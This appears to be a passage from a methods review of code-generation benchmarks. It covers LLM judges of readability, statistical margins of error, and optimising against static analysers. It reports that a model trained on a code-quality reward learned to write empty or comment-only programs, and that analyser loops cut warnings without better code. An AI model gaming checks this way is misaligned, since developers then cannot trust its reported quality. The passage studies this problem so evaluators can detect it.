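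Judging code quality is harder than judging correctness because no test can check it. On CoReEval, a benchmark of code readability that Kadam cites, language models' scores correlated with human ratings at 0.25 for Java and 0.02 for Python. The models' scores therefore accounted for about 6% of the variation in the Java ratings (0.25²) and almost none in the Python ratings. An older formula based on measurable features of the code did better on Java, at 0.31. Any disagreement among the human raters would also have lowered these correlations.

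Kadam's own judge did much better. Claude Opus 5.5 graded programs with a written rubric and a correction for length. Its scores had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the average of two human raters, similar to the raters' correlation of 0.66 with each other. The raters were Kadam and a colleague, who may share standards that other programmers don't. Still, the contrast with CoReEval shows that a judge's accuracy depends on the model, the rubric and the code, so testers should check it against people each time.

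Kadam used a second judge, GPT-6.1 Sol, because Claude Opus 5.5 was grading some of its own programs. The two judges' rankings of 13 models had a correlation of 0.79. This is enough to separate strong models from weak ones, but the order of models with similar scores can easily change depending on the judge.

### Optimising against the measuring tool

An analyser or judge can become less reliable when developers use it to improve code. A warning may disappear because the model fixed the flaw, or because it rewrote the code in a form that the analyser doesn't recognise. A technique that keeps any change that reduces the number of warnings rewards both. In one study that Kadam cites, human reviewers rejected 55% of revisions that had passed CodeQL. In another, researchers trained a model with a reward for code quality alone, and it learned to write programs that were empty or contained only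 comments.

To measure this effect, Kadam compared ten techniques on four models. Techniques that criticise and revise code call the model several times, so comparing them with a single attempt would be unfair. Kadam therefore gave each technique the same number of calls as a simple baseline, best-of-n. This baseline samples n programs, discards those that fail the examples in the prompt, and keeps the one with the fewest serious analyser warnings. It is a stronger baseline than choosing one of the samples at random.

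One of the techniques, an analyser loop, shows the model up to three warnings at a time from Pylint, Bandit and Safety, and keeps a revision only if there are fewer warnings and the visible tests still pass. The table shows results for Claude Opus 5.5, with each method limited to four calls.

| Measure | One attempt | Best of four | Analyser loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintainability warnings per 1,000 lines | 21.4 | 15.3 | 7.8 |
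| Programs with a security warning | 42.7% | 31.2% | 13.8% |
| Judge's score for readability and maintainability (1 to 5) | 4.30 | 4.73 | 4.53 |
| Functional and secure on CWEVAL | 74.9% | 78.2% | 79.9% |
| Correct on HumanEval, EvalPlus tests | 96.4% | 98.1% | 90.2% |

The loop roughly halved the number of warnings compared with best-of-four, but the judge rated its code lower and fewer programs worked. Its 1.7-point gain on CWEVAL is well within the margin of error of 5.4 points. Results for the other models were similar. On four measures that don't use the analysers' warnings, the loop was clearly better than best-of-four in one of 16 comparisons and clearly worse in five, though it would have looked much better every time if judged only by the number of warnings.

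The 66 published techniques gave a similar result. Kadam ran them on Gemma 4 31B, and 51 appeared to help when compared with a single attempt. Kadam also compared each technique with best-of-n on the main quality it was supposed to improve. One was better by more than the margin of error, 22 were worse by more than the margin, and the other 43 were within it. With 66 comparisons at the usual 95% level, chance alone would produce about two apparent wins (66 × 0.025), so the single success is doubtful.

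The techniques may still be useful, because the margin of error on CWEVAL was typically about six points and the experiment could have missed smaller improvements. Many techniques also made fewer calls than the baseline's average of 4.2. But when Kadam matched the budgets more closely, the number of techniques that beat best-of-n on every measure of their target (ignoring the margin of error) rose only from 16 to 19.

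Results for the 29 security techniques depended heavily on the measure. Compared with best-of-n, 23 triggered fewer warnings from CyberSecEval's detector, but only six had a higher joint rate on CWEVAL. The joint rate is better evidence because the detector misses many flaws. The remedy is to measure success with a tool that the technique did not use, and to check that the code still works.

### How much is chance

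A benchmark's tasks are a small sample of all the tasks that its designers could have chosen, and a different selection would give a different score. For a pass rate p on N independent tasks, an approximate 95% confidence interval is

p ± 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / N)

A pass rate of 25% on 450 tasks has a standard error of √(0.25 × 0.75 / 450), or about 0.020. Multiplying by 1.96 gives 0.040, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 21% to 29%.

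The same formula gives these margins for scores close to those reported earlier:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Pass rate | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| CWEVAL | 119 | 50% | ±9.0 points |
| HumanEval | 164 | 90% | ±4.6 points |
| SusVibes | 186 | 12% | ±4.7 points |
| BaxBench | 392 | 35% | ±4.7 points |
| Last Secure Code Benchmark | 450 | 25% | ±4.0 points |

To halve a margin, a benchmark needs four times as many tasks.

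The Last Secure Code Benchmark has three tasks for each of its 150 flaws. A model that avoids a flaw in one task often avoids it in the others too, so a margin of error calculated as if all 450 tasks were independent is too small. For Claude Fable 5, which scored 25.1%, treating each group of three as a unit gives a margin of about 5.8 points. The same problem affects any benchmark with many versions of each task, including most robustness tests.

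Results can also vary from run to run on the same tasks. Kadam ran every configuration three times and found that this variation was usually much smaller than the uncertainty due to the choice of tasks. Adding tasks therefore helps more than adding runs. Reporting the variation takes little work once the runs are done, but only a minority of the studies in Kadam's review did so.

Two models may differ in ability even if their intervals overlap. When both attempt the same tasks, the comparison depends only on the tasks that one solved and the other didn't. Suppose one model solves 14 more of the 450 tasks than another, a lead of 3.1 points. If it alone solved 22 tasks and the other alone solved eight, the lead is about 2.6 times its standard error (14/√30) and is unlikely to be due to chance. If those counts were 57 and 43, the lead would be only 1.4 times its standard error (14/√100), and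 chance could easily explain it. The pass rates are the same in both cases, so readers can distinguish the cases only if the researchers publish the result for every task.

A confidence interval accounts for chance in the choice of tasks, but not for memorized answers, faulty tests or a biased judge, so a score with a narrow interval can still be wrong. With 10,000 tasks, GPT-4o could accept 71% of programs that carry a "correct code" comment when only half of them work, and the margin of error would be less than one percentage point.
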